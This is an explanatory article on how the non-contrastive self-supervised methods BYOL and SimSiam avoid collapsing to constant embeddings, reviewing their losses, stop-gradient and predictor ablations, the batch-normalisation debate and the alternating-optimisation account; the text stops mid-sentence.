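# Self-supervised objectives that collapse at their optimum yet train stably: BYOL, SimSiam and their successors

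## What are BYOL and SimSiam, and why would a constant output satisfy them perfectly?

BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) and SimSiam are two methods for training a neural network to turn images into useful lists of numbers without human labels. Researchers at DeepMind and Imperial College published BYOL in 2020, and Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He of Facebook AI Research published SimSiam later that year. Both methods train a network to give matching outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. A network that gave the same output for every photograph would meet this goal perfectly but be useless, and neither method's objective penalizes it. In practice, training usually produces a network whose outputs carry enough information to sort photographs into a thousand categories with more than 70% accuracy.

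### Learning from two views

Self-supervised learning means training on unlabelled data with a task built from the data themselves. In these methods, the task uses views, which are altered copies of a data point. BYOL takes most of its recipe for views from SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced at Google in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The recipe cuts a random patch covering 8% to 100% of the photograph, resizes it, sometimes flips it, shifts its brightness and colours, and sometimes blurs it or removes the colour. Without the colour changes, a network could match two crops of the same photograph by colour alone, because such crops usually have similar colours.

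Two such views of a dog differ in nearly every pixel but usually both show the dog. The network being trained, the encoder, maps each view to a vector, its embedding. If the two embeddings agree, the encoder has discarded the differences in cropping and lighting, and the hope is that it has kept the content of the picture. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the embeddings. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

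Researchers use labels only after training, to measure what the encoder has learned. In the usual test, a linear probe, they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its embeddings with labelled examples, and measure its accuracy on held-out images. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, random guessing scores 0.1%. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) reported 74.3% for BYOL with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. SimCLR had reached 69.3% with the same network, and the best fully supervised baseline the paper cites reached 78.9%.

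### One training step of BYOL

BYOL uses two networks with the same layout but separate weights. The online network has weights $\theta$, which are updated by gradients. The target network has weights $\xi$ and produces the vectors that the online network must match. Each contains a ResNet with a 2,048-dimensional output and a small projector that reduces this to 256 dimensions. After training, users discard the projector and keep the ResNet. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) treat the ResNet and projector as a single encoder $f$, which doesn't affect the analysis because the loss acts only on the projector's output. The online network also has a predictor $g_\psi$, a small network that predicts the embedding of one view from the embedding of the other.

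A single step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images, 4,096 in the main experiments, and make two views $x$ and $y$ of each.
2. Pass $x$ through the online encoder and the predictor to get the prediction $g_\psi(f_\theta(x))$.
3. Pass $y$ through the target encoder to get the target $f_\xi(y)$.
4. Rescale both vectors to length one and take the squared distance between them. Swap the roles of $x$ and $y$, do the same again, and add the two results.
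5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to $\theta$ and $\psi$ only, treating the target as a constant, and update those weights.
6. Move the target weights slightly towards the online weights: $\xi \leftarrow \alpha\xi + (1-\alpha)\theta$.

Step 5 treats the target as a constant, which is called a stop-gradient. Step 6 makes the target network an exponential moving average (EMA) of the online network, so it is called an EMA target. BYOL starts $\alpha$ at 0.996 and raises it to 1 during training. At 0.996, each training step moves the target weights 0.4% of the way to the online weights, so the target is roughly an average of the last 250 versions of the online network.

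BYOL trains a network to predict the outputs of a lagging copy of itself. The idea came from an experiment in which Grill and colleagues froze a randomly initialised network, which scored 1.4% under a linear probe, and trained a second network to predict its outputs. The second network's embeddings were much better, scoring 18.8%. BYOL repeats this process continuously, using each improved network to update the next target.

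### One training step of SimSiam

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, describe SimSiam as BYOL without the moving average. A single encoder $f$ maps views $x_1$ and $x_2$ to embeddings $z_1 = f(x_1)$ and $z_2 = f(x_2)$, and the predictor $h$ gives $p_1 = h(z_1)$ and $p_2 = h(z_2)$. The loss averages two comparisons, $p_1$ with $z_2$ and $p_2$ with $z_1$, and the stop-gradient applies to the $z$ in each.

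In SimSiam, the same weights produce both the prediction and the target, but they receive a gradient only through the prediction. This safeguard, the stop-gradient, takes one line of the published pseudocode. The target is held constant within each update and changes at the next step because the encoder has changed. SimSiam uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a default batch size of 512 images, much smaller than BYOL's. In Chen and He's comparison, after 800 passes through ImageNet, SimSiam scored 71.3% under a linear probe and their own reproduction of BYOL scored 74.3%.

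Both methods also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. For plain gradient descent this has the same effect as adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|\theta\|^2 + \|\psi\|^2)$ to the loss, for a small constant $\lambda$.

### The loss, and the constant that minimises it

For analysis the most convenient way to write the objective is the one that Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, use: half the squared distance between the predictor's output and the stop-gradient target, averaged over images and pairs of views. With $\mathrm{sg}$ for stop-gradient,

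$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\big\|\,g_\psi(f_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}[f_\xi(y)]\,\big\|^2 .$$

SimSiam is the case $\xi = \theta$. Chen and He write each comparison as a negative cosine similarity instead:

$$D(p_1, z_2) = -\,\frac{p_1}{\|p_1\|}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sg}[z_2]}{\|z_2\|} .$$

For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one, $\tfrac12\|a-b\|^2 = 1 - a\cdot b$, so the two forms of the loss differ only by the constant 1. BYOL still works without the rescaling to unit length, though less well. Grill and colleagues got 67.4% accuracy with the plain squared distance, against 72.5% for the normal version at the same length of training. Results about the plain form therefore apply to a method that works in practice.

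Now let the encoder ignore its input and return the same non-zero vector $c$ for every view, and let the predictor leave $c$ unchanged. Then for every image and every pair of views

$$\tfrac12\|g(f(x)) - f(y)\|^2 = \tfrac12\|c - c\|^2 = 0,$$
$$-\,\frac{c\cdot c}{\|c\|\,\|c\|} = -1 .$$

A squared distance cannot fall below zero and a cosine cannot exceed one, so both values are global minima. Any $c$ achieves them, and a network can easily output a constant if its last layer has zero weights and keeps its bias. Ponce and colleagues identify a second family of solutions for the plain squared form, in which the encoder outputs zero and the predictor maps zero to zero. In theory, weight decay favors collapse even more. If a penalty on every weight is added to the plain squared form, setting all the weights to zero gives a total of exactly zero, and every other setting gives a larger total.

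Like a constant encoder, an encoder that gave all views of one photograph the same embedding, and different photographs different embeddings, would bring the matching term to zero. On real images, though, the term is lower for the constant encoder, because a useful encoder leaves some mismatch between views. One crop of a street scene may hold only sky and another only a car door, and an encoder that keeps much information about its input will not map both to the same point.

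### How contrastive methods rule the constant out

SimCLR belongs to the older contrastive family, which trains on mismatched pairs as well as matched ones. From a batch of $N$ images it makes $2N$ views. For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ a fixed scale, the temperature. The numerator grows when partners agree. The denominator contains every other view in the batch, so the loss also falls when embeddings of different images move apart.

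A constant encoder makes all $2N-1$ terms of the denominator equal to the numerator, which gives a high loss of $\log(2N-1)$. With two images in the batch and a temperature of 1, the loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. It drops to about 0.24 if the encoder instead maps the two images to opposite points of the sphere, keeping each image's views together. Wang and Isola (2020) proved a more general result in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. As the number of mismatched pairs grows, the loss, minus a term that depends only on that number, approaches the sum of two parts. The first is lowest exactly when matched views coincide. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, provided an encoder that does this exists. A constant encoder minimizes the first part but not the second.

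Contrastive methods need many comparisons between different items. When Grill and colleagues cut the batch from 4,096 images to 256, the accuracy of their SimCLR reproduction fell from 67.9% to 64.3%, while BYOL's fell only from 72.5% to 71.8%. BYOL and SimSiam are non-contrastive, meaning they train only on matched views and never push different items apart. This avoids the comparisons but also removes the loss term that made a constant output a bad solution.

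### Complete and dimensional collapse

In the case just described, called complete collapse, the encoder gives every input the same embedding. In dimensional collapse, a milder failure, embeddings vary from image to image but only within a few of the available dimensions. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes this as redundancy, where different coordinates of the embedding carry the same information, so a matrix of embeddings has lower rank than its size allows.

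A contrastive loss, which pushes different items apart, rules out the constant solution at its optimum but gives a much weaker guarantee against wasted dimensions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes and collected its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. They then computed the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measure how much the embeddings vary along each independent direction. Some had dropped to zero, so part of the space was empty even though the embeddings were far from constant.

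### What needs explaining

A constant encoder also perfectly solves the matching task in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts the embedding of one part of an input from another part, such as a hidden region of a video from the visible remainder, so the parts play the role of the views in BYOL and SimSiam. According to Ponce and colleagues, V-JEPA, a video model of this kind, trains with the same EMA procedure as BYOL.

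They also give the cleanest statement of the difficulty. Write $F(\theta,\psi,\xi)$ for the average loss when the online encoder has weights $\theta$ and the target encoder has weights $\xi$. The objective one would naturally write down for a single shared encoder is $E(\theta,\psi) = F(\theta,\psi,\theta)$. Since $\theta$ then appears in two places, its true gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta E = \nabla_\theta F + \nabla_\xi F \quad\text{at } \xi = \theta .$$

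SimSiam and BYOL both use the first part of the gradient and discard the second, and BYOL updates $\xi$ by averaging. Suppose the two views are single numbers $x$ and $y$, the encoder multiplies by $w$, and the predictor multiplies by $p$, so the error is $r = pwx - wy$. The full derivative of $\tfrac12 r^2$ with respect to $w$ is $r(px - y)$, and the stop-gradient version is $r\,px$. The missing term, $-ry$, would move the target towards the prediction. With that term, the optimiser can reduce the error by making better predictions or by making the targets easier to predict. The stop-gradient removes the second option from the calculation of each update, although the targets still move because the weights that produce them change.

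The constant solution is therefore a global minimum of $E$, but neither procedure follows the gradient of $E$. Ponce and colleagues proved that, in general, the procedures' steps do not follow the gradient of any smooth function. Even so, the error at a constant solution is zero, so the stop-gradient update is also zero and, leaving weight decay aside, a network that arrived there would stay. In the example, $w = 0$ gives $r = 0$ and both derivatives vanish. Grill and colleagues accept that BYOL has such undesirable resting points and report only that their experiments did not end at one.

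We therefore need to explain why training that starts from ordinary random weights does not reach the constant output, even though that output is a resting point with the best possible loss. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, its loss fell quickly to $-1$. They proposed an account of what SimSiam might be optimising, but said that it does not explain why collapse fails to occur. Five years later, *A theoretical framework for self-supervised contrastive learning for continuous dependent data* (2025) still calls it unclear how non-contrastive methods avoid complete collapse, while noting that the case of linear encoders has been studied in detail.

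## Which parts of the training procedure prevent collapse?

When Grill and colleagues submitted BYOL to NeurIPS in 2020, all three reviewers wanted a better explanation of why matched pairs were enough. One thought the method too simple to be true and had tried and failed to reproduce it. Nobody had a proof, so researchers ran ablations, removing or altering one component of the training procedure at a time and training again. These experiments point to the stop-gradient and the predictor as the parts that prevent collapse. They also overturned the early beliefs that BYOL needs its slow-moving target network and that it implicitly compares images through its batch normalisation layers.

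### Training without the stop-gradient

Chen and He tested the stop-gradient by training SimSiam on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) with and without it, changing nothing else. With the stop-gradient, the encoder reached 67.7% accuracy under a linear probe, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over five runs. Without it, accuracy was 0.1%, no better than random guessing.

A score of 0.1% could mean either collapse or divergence, but the loss had gone straight to its minimum, which rules out divergence. Chen and He also measured the spread of the outputs by rescaling every embedding to length one and taking the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. This is zero for a constant encoder and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for embeddings that point evenly in all directions, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For SimSiam's 2,048 coordinates, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.022.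 The standard deviation was zero in the run without the stop-gradient and stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the normal run.

The collapsed run still had its predictor, batch normalisation and rescaling to unit length, so those parts cannot prevent collapse on their own. BYOL also collapsed, with 0.3% accuracy, when Grill and colleagues computed the targets with the online network and let the gradient flow into them.

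### Why the stop-gradient needs a predictor

SimSiam also scored 0.1% when Chen and He kept the stop-gradient and removed the predictor. Here a short calculation explains the failure. Write $C(a,b)$ for the negative cosine similarity of two vectors. Without a predictor, SimSiam's loss compares $z_1$ with a fixed $z_2$, then $z_2$ with a fixed $z_1$, and averages the two. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[\tfrac12 C(z_1,\mathrm{sg}[z_2]) + \tfrac12 C(z_2,\mathrm{sg}[z_1])\Big] = \tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta C(z_1,z_2).$$

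Without the predictor, each half of SimSiam's symmetrized loss updates one embedding and treats the other as a constant. The combined gradient points in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient, but is half the size.

In the earlier example with single numbers, the error without a predictor ($p = 1$) is $w(x-y)$, and averaging the stop-gradient derivative over the two directions gives $\tfrac12 w(x-y)^2$. This has the same sign as $w$ whenever the views differ, so gradient descent shrinks $w$ towards zero. Chen and He found that a one-sided loss, which predicts in only one direction, also fails without a predictor. The calculation covers that case on average, because both views come from the same random process and are interchangeable.

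In BYOL the target has older weights than the online network, so the two halves do not cancel exactly. Removing the predictor still reduced accuracy from 72.5% for the full method at 300 epochs to 0.2%. The predictor matters much less when the loss includes a contrastive term, which pushes different images apart. With this term and an EMA target, Grill and colleagues got 70.9% with a predictor and 70.7% without.

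The predictor also has to learn. When Chen and He froze it at its random initial weights, training never converged and SimSiam scored 1.5%. The loss stayed high, which shows that the model had not collapsed. They concluded that the predictor must keep adapting to the encoder's current embeddings. Consistent with this, accuracy rose slightly, to 68.1%, when they kept the predictor's learning rate constant and decayed only the encoder's. However, they reached 55.0% without a predictor in a variant that used a running average of each image's past embeddings as the target.

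### Is the slow-moving target necessary?

BYOL's ablations initially suggested that the EMA target was just as important. Grill and colleagues varied the averaging rate $\alpha$ from 1 (a frozen target) to 0 (a target copied from the online network at every step).

| Starting value of $\alpha$ | Accuracy at 300 epochs |
|---|---|
| 1 (frozen random network) | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% |
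| 0.9 | 68.4% |
| 0 (instant copy) | 0.3% |

The frozen target network is the random-target experiment that inspired BYOL. It avoids collapse because its targets differ from image to image and never change, so a constant output fits them poorly. But accuracy stays low because the targets never improve. The exact decay rate matters little between 0.9 and 0.999. Copying the online network into the target at every step fails, even with a stop-gradient and a predictor. The same setting scores 5.5% elsewhere in the paper and 3.2% in another set of runs that varied widely, all far below a working method's accuracy.

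SimSiam also has no moving average, and it works. The BYOL team's account of what the EMA target does helps to reconcile the two results. Suppose the predictor is always the best possible one for the current embeddings. For the plain squared distance, it then outputs the average target given the embedding $z$, and the remaining error is the variance of the target $z'$ around that average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q^\star(z)-z'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z'_i \mid z).$$

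Discarding information from $z$ can never lower this variance, so making the online network's output constant does not reduce it. Grill and colleagues proposed that a slow target helps by giving the predictor time to stay near its optimum. If they are right, a predictor that learns faster should have the same effect.

They tested this by copying the online weights straight into the target and multiplying the predictor's learning rate. At double the normal rate accuracy was 62.8%, at ten times 66.6%, and at twenty times 66.3%. To check that the predictor in particular had to speed up, they also varied the rate of the projector, the last part of the encoder. Some of the results, all without a moving average:

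| Projector's rate | Predictor at ×1 | Predictor at ×2 | Predictor at ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 3.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% |
| ×2 | 2.0% | 15.8% | 66.3% |
| ×10 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Training works well only when the predictor learns faster than the projector. Speeding up both together helps little, so their relative speed matters more than their absolute speed. Using regression to find the best linear predictor for each batch, instead of training one, also worked without a moving average, though less well (52.5% accuracy).

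These results appeared in a revised version of the BYOL paper at about the time Chen and He published SimSiam. The first version had reported only that BYOL fails without a moving average, and Chen and He challenged the conclusion that the moving average prevents collapse. The two groups now agree that it is not needed to prevent collapse. It does improve accuracy, since the best BYOL run without it is still more than five points below the standard method. It is still unclear why SimSiam needs no special learning rate for its predictor. SimSiam also differs from BYOL in several other ways, including the optimiser and the placement of batch normalisation, and the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

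### Symmetry, rescaling and batch size

Several other choices affect accuracy but don't determine whether training collapses. SimSiam reached 64.8% accuracy with a one-sided loss and 68.1% with a two-sided one, and drawing twice as many pairs for the one-sided loss recovered most of the difference. Chen and He also replaced cosine similarity with cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between probability distributions, and still got 63.2%.

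Rescaling the vectors to unit length seems to play a larger part, though BYOL still works without it. Tian and colleagues analysed the plain squared distance and found that embeddings escape collapse if the augmentations are strong enough relative to weight decay, so heavy weight decay could still cause collapse. *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics* (Bao, 2023) extended the analysis to the cosine loss and concluded that rescaling makes training more robust against such collapse.

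Batch size has little effect on SimSiam's accuracy over a wide range. Accuracy was 66.1% with 64 images per batch, 67.9% to 68.1% with 256 to 2,048, and 64.0% with 4,096. Chen and He attribute the drop at 4,096 to their plain optimiser, which handles very large batches badly even in supervised training. A method that relied on comparing many images within a batch should lose far more accuracy with small batches.

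BYOL's accuracy fell to 69.6% with batches of 128 images and to 59.7% with batches of 64, where it had almost no advantage left over SimCLR. Grill and colleagues attributed the drop to batch normalisation, the only part of their procedure that depends on batch size. One NeurIPS reviewer was unconvinced, arguing that 128 images should be plenty for batch normalisation.

### Does batch normalisation supply hidden negative examples?

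Batch normalisation is a standard layer in image networks. It rescales each coordinate $x$ of a layer's activations using the other images in the batch:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained. The output for one photograph therefore depends on which other photographs happen to be in the batch. So BYOL could in principle be comparing different images even though its loss never does.

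Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht came to this idea by accident when they built BYOL on top of their code for MoCo, a contrastive method, and left batch normalisation out of the projector and predictor. The encoder learned nothing. They described their later findings in *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a post on the blog of the AI company Imbue. Their tests trained a small network, ResNet-18, for ten epochs on STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

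BYOL scored 57.7% on a linear probe with batch normalisation in both the projector and the predictor, 55.3% with it in the projector alone, and 48% with it in the predictor alone. With it in neither, the score was 28.3%, about the same as an untrained network's 28.8%. Layer normalisation, which rescales each image's activations without using other images, gave 29.4%. This control was the most important evidence, because it suggested that BYOL needed information about the rest of the batch and that rescaling alone was not enough.

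Without normalisation, the embeddings had collapsed. Those of different images had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, as high as for two views of the same image. With batch normalisation, the similarity was 0.27 for different images and 0.88 for two views of the same image. Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that batch normalisation removes whatever the images in a batch have in common, so that each image is in effect contrasted with the batch average. The other images would then act as implicit negative examples, and BYOL would be a contrastive method after all.

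Batch normalisation does not make collapse impossible, despite a claim that it does. In BYOL's projector and predictor it acts only on the hidden layer, and the linear layer after it can still output a constant if its weights are zero. SimSiam, published a few months after that claim, collapsed without the stop-gradient even though its network had batch normalisation throughout.

Imbue's *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with 'Bootstrap Your Own Latent'"* (2020) describes longer runs in which networks with no batch normalisation anywhere collapsed and then recovered. One, trained with a particular weight decay setting, reached 56% after 320 epochs. Another, with standardised weights, reached 51%. LARS, the optimiser in BYOL's original recipe, also allowed recovery at a learning rate of 0.2 but not at 0.1. LARS sets a separate learning rate for each layer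 and raises it when the layer's gradient is small. Since collapse makes the gradients in the early layers vanish, LARS takes large steps there and can move the network out of the collapsed state. Fetterman and Albrecht regarded these methods as fragile alternatives to batch normalisation.

Richemond, Grill and colleagues on the BYOL team replied in October 2020 with *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, which began by confirming part of the claim on ImageNet. Removing every batch normalisation layer cut BYOL's accuracy to 0.1%, as did replacing them all with layer normalisation. The same replacement lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only about a point. However, BYOL still reached 72.1% with batch normalisation only in the ResNet, compared with 73.2% with it everywhere. Fetterman and Albrecht had seen collapse in a similar arrangement, and Richemond and colleagues thought the choice of optimiser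 might explain the difference.

*BYOL works even without batch statistics* tests the hypothesis that batch normalisation helps by correcting badly scaled initial weights. Poor scaling makes any deep network hard to train, and in BYOL it also harms the first targets, because the same network produces them. The paper runs one batch through the network before training and records the mean and standard deviation at each batch normalisation layer. It then replaces these layers with trainable scales and offsets, set so that the network starts out with the same scaling. During training, no image's output depended on any other image, yet BYOL still reached 65.7% accuracy after 1,000 epochs, so hidden negative examples cannot be necessary to prevent collapse.

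This left open whether they accounted for the rest of BYOL's accuracy, which was 74.3% with batch normalisation. Richemond and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within a single image, and weight standardisation, which gives the incoming weights of each unit a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Neither uses other images. After they retuned the learning rate, weight decay and EMA rate, accuracy was 73.9%, so a hidden comparison between images could explain at most 0.4 points.

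Batch statistics can prevent complete collapse when they strictly constrain the output. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to match two views with no predictor and no stop-gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network collapsed and scored 35.4%. Batch normalisation on the final output, without the trainable $\gamma$ and $\beta$, forced every coordinate to vary and raised the score to 70.9%. But the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.99, so the embeddings varied along little more than a single line, an extreme case of dimensional collapse. Restoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$ lowered accuracy to 10%, which is chance, because the network could again shrink its output by shrinking $\gamma$.

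Normalising across a batch can keep embeddings apart and makes BYOL much easier to train, as Fetterman and Albrecht argued. However, experiments by Richemond and colleagues contradicted their stronger claim that BYOL works because of this normalisation.

### Which components are necessary?

The table applies to BYOL and SimSiam as published. A method with an additional safeguard, such as the strict output normalisation just described, can avoid collapse without some of the parts marked necessary.

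| Component | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Necessary | SimSiam falls from 67.7% to 0.1% without it |
| Trained predictor | Necessary | Without one, SimSiam scores 0.1% and BYOL 0.2%; a frozen random one gives 1.5% |
| EMA target | Replaceable | SimSiam has none; BYOL reaches 66.9% without it if the predictor learns faster |
| Batch normalisation | Replaceable | Two methods that ignore other images give 73.9% together, against 74.3% |
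| Rescaling to unit length | Helpful | BYOL scores 72.5% with it and 67.4% without |
| Two-sided loss | Helpful | SimSiam scores 68.1% with it and 64.8% without |
| Large batches | Helpful, up to a point | SimSiam loses 2 points at 64 images, BYOL about 13 |

The calculation for SimSiam without a predictor shows why the stop-gradient does not prevent collapse on its own, and so why SimSiam needs the predictor. It does not explain why the two together prevent collapse.

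## Is the stop-gradient a form of alternating optimisation?

Chen and He proposed that SimSiam optimises two sets of variables, the encoder's weights and a target vector for each image, and that training alternates between them. The stop-gradient would then be an ordinary part of the algorithm, because alternating optimisation holds the targets fixed while it updates the weights. The proposal explains the form of SimSiam's update well, but alternation alone leads to collapse, both in a short calculation and in later experiments.

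### From free targets to SimSiam

The derivation starts without a predictor. Give each image $i$ its own target vector $\eta_i$, which the optimiser may set to anything, and let $v$ be a random view of that image. The loss is

$$L(\theta,\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,v}\,\big\|f_\theta(v)-\eta_i\big\|^2 .$$

Chen and He minimise this objective in rounds of two steps, each over one set of variables. They compare the procedure to k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. They also call it EM-like, after expectation-maximisation, a family of statistical algorithms that alternate between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model.

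1. Fix the weights and solve for the targets. Each image is a separate problem, and the vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean. The best target is therefore the average embedding over views, $\eta_i = \mathbb{E}_v[f_\theta(v)]$.
2. Fix the targets and solve for the weights. The targets are now constants, so no gradient flows into them. This is the stop-gradient.

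Two shortcuts turn this into SimSiam's update. The first replaces the average over all views with the embedding of a single random view $v'$. The second replaces the full solution for the weights with one gradient step, of size $\gamma$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(v)-\mathrm{sg}[f_\theta(v')]\big\|^2 .$$

The result is SimSiam with no predictor. Chen and He suggest that the predictor makes up for the first shortcut. The best predictor under squared distance outputs an average of its targets, so over many epochs it could learn the average over views that a single-view target leaves out.

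### Chen and He's tests

If SimSiam alternates between two optimisation problems, it should still work when each round contains many encoder steps. Chen and He tested this by computing and storing the targets for the next $k$ batches, taking $k$ gradient steps, and then computing new targets.

| Gradient steps per round | ImageNet accuracy at 100 epochs |
|---|---|
| 1 (SimSiam) | 68.1% |
| 10 | 68.7% |
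| 100 | 68.9% |
| One epoch, about 2,500 steps | 67.0% |

The targets can evidently be thousands of steps out of date without much harm. But all these runs kept the predictor, so they don't show that alternation works on its own.

In the other test, Chen and He removed the predictor and used a moving average of each image's past embeddings as its target, weighting the old target 80% and the new embedding 20%. This variant reached 55.0%, which they took as support for their view of the predictor.

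But a moving average both averages over views and retains embeddings from older versions of the encoder. Each image comes up once per epoch, so its target reflects roughly the last five epochs, or more than 12,000 steps. BYOL's EMA target initially covers only about 100 steps in the runs where removing the predictor caused failure. The age of the targets could therefore explain the 55.0% result just as well as the averaging does.

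### The alternating problem also has a constant solution

If the encoder outputs $c$ for every view and every $\eta_i$ equals $c$, the loss $L$ is zero. K-means has no such solution because its centres must fit fixed data points, whereas Chen and He's problem optimises both the encoder and every $\eta_i$.

Substituting the best targets back into the loss gives a stronger result:

$$\min_\eta L(\theta,\eta) = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathrm{Var}_v\big[f_\theta(v)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(v)-f_\theta(v')\big\|^2 ,$$

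where the variance is summed over coordinates. The right-hand side is the plain matching loss, with no predictor and no stop-gradient. Exact alternation can only lower this loss or leave it unchanged, so it has no built-in resistance to collapse.

The single-view shortcut is also nearly harmless. Given the image, $v'$ is independent of $v$, so using $f_\theta(v')$ in place of the average adds noise to the gradient but does not change its expected value. If the predictor only corrected for this shortcut, SimSiam should not depend on the predictor so heavily.

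The earlier example with single numbers shows where exact alternation leads. The encoder multiplies each view by $w$. Suppose that the views average zero over the whole dataset, and that 90% of their variance comes from differences between images and 10% from differences between views of the same image. Write $m$ for an image's average view. The best target is $wm$, and the best new weight given those targets is

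$$w' = w\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]} = 0.9\,w .$$

The embeddings shrink by 10% in every round, and after 50 rounds only 0.5% of their original size is left.

We now add a predictor that multiplies the embedding by $p$. The best $p$ for the current embeddings is 0.9, because an extreme view usually comes from a less extreme image. With $p$ held at 0.9, the best new weight is $w' = w$. The predictor does the shrinking that the encoder would otherwise do, so the embeddings keep their size.

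Chen and He never claimed that their hypothesis explains the absence of collapse, but they tentatively suggested that the starting point helps. A randomly initialised network is unlikely to produce constant targets, and the optimiser never computes a gradient for all the targets jointly, so it may have difficulty reaching a constant from there. SimSiam without a predictor collapses even though it also starts from a random network and never computes that gradient, so the starting point may matter but can't be the whole explanation.

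### Does the predictor estimate an average over views?

In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that Chen and He confuse the two sides of the loss. In the alternating problem, the average over views is the target, so it belongs on the side without a gradient, which is where Chen and He put the moving average in their test. SimSiam's predictor is on the other side, where gradients flow through it into the encoder.

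Zhang and colleagues tested whether the predictor helps by supplying an average target, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In what they call Mirror SimSiam, the predictor processes the target and the encoder's own embedding has to match the result. If the predictor did help in that way, this arrangement should work at least as well as the original. They report that it collapsed, although they stopped the run early because the loss became undefined. Putting the predictor on both sides also led to collapse.

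The scalar example gives the same pattern. The middle column of the table shows what remains of $w$ after one round when the predictor is optimal for the current embeddings.

| Position of the predictor | $w$ after one round | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online side only (SimSiam) | 1.00 | 66.62% |
| None | 0.90 | 1% |
| Both sides | 0.90 | 1% |
| Target side only (Mirror SimSiam) | 0.81 | 1% |

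With the predictor on the target side, the predictor shrinks the target by 10% and the encoder then shrinks by another 10% to fit it. With predictors on both sides, the two cancel, so the encoder shrinks as if there were none. The calculation assumes plain squared distance, while these experiments used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. With several dimensions, however, the parts of the embedding that vary between views would shrink relative to any part that is the same for every image, so the constant part would come to dominate after rescaling to unit length.

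Zhang and colleagues also computed the average over views directly. They made 10 views of each image in the same batch, removed the predictor, and matched the first embedding to the average of the other nine, with a stop-gradient on the average. The encoder collapsed with both 10 and 25 views. With a moving average like Chen and He's, the encoder reached 46.57%, although its embeddings were only about half as spread out as evenly scattered ones.

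An accurate average from the current encoder fails, while a rougher average that includes old embeddings partly works. This is strong evidence against Chen and He's account of the predictor, and it suggests that the moving average helped because its targets were old. In the example, targets with 80% weight on the past cut the shrinkage from 10% to 2% per round. Old targets may delay collapse long enough for the encoder to learn something, without removing its cause.

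Another argument in the same paper is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to recover the encoder's embedding from the predictor's output, and accuracy dropped only slightly when they used the recovered vectors as targets. They reason that if the predictor's output were an average over views, no network could recover one particular view from it. But the small drop shows only that the recovered vectors make good targets, and vectors could be good targets without containing the details of a particular view.

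The predictor learns an average over all the images and views that could have produced the embedding it receives. This equals the average for a single image only when the embedding identifies that image. *BYOL learning dynamics are simple and well understood* (2024), a blog post, bases an intuitive explanation on this. If the predictor is nearly optimal and the targets are fixed, the encoder can reduce the error by sending different images to different regions, because the predictor can then output a separate average for each region. The post acknowledges that this does not always hold. This role for averaging is still more plausible than the one Chen and He propose, since it depends on the predictor being on the online side.

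### Alternating two separate encoders

SimSiam's alternation is only implicit, because one set of weights produces both the predictions and the targets. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alternates explicitly between two encoders with separate random initial weights. The first trains for a full pass over the data while the second stays frozen, and then they swap roles.

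The objective comes from mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ of two views and a scoring function $T$, here cosine similarity, the mutual information is at least

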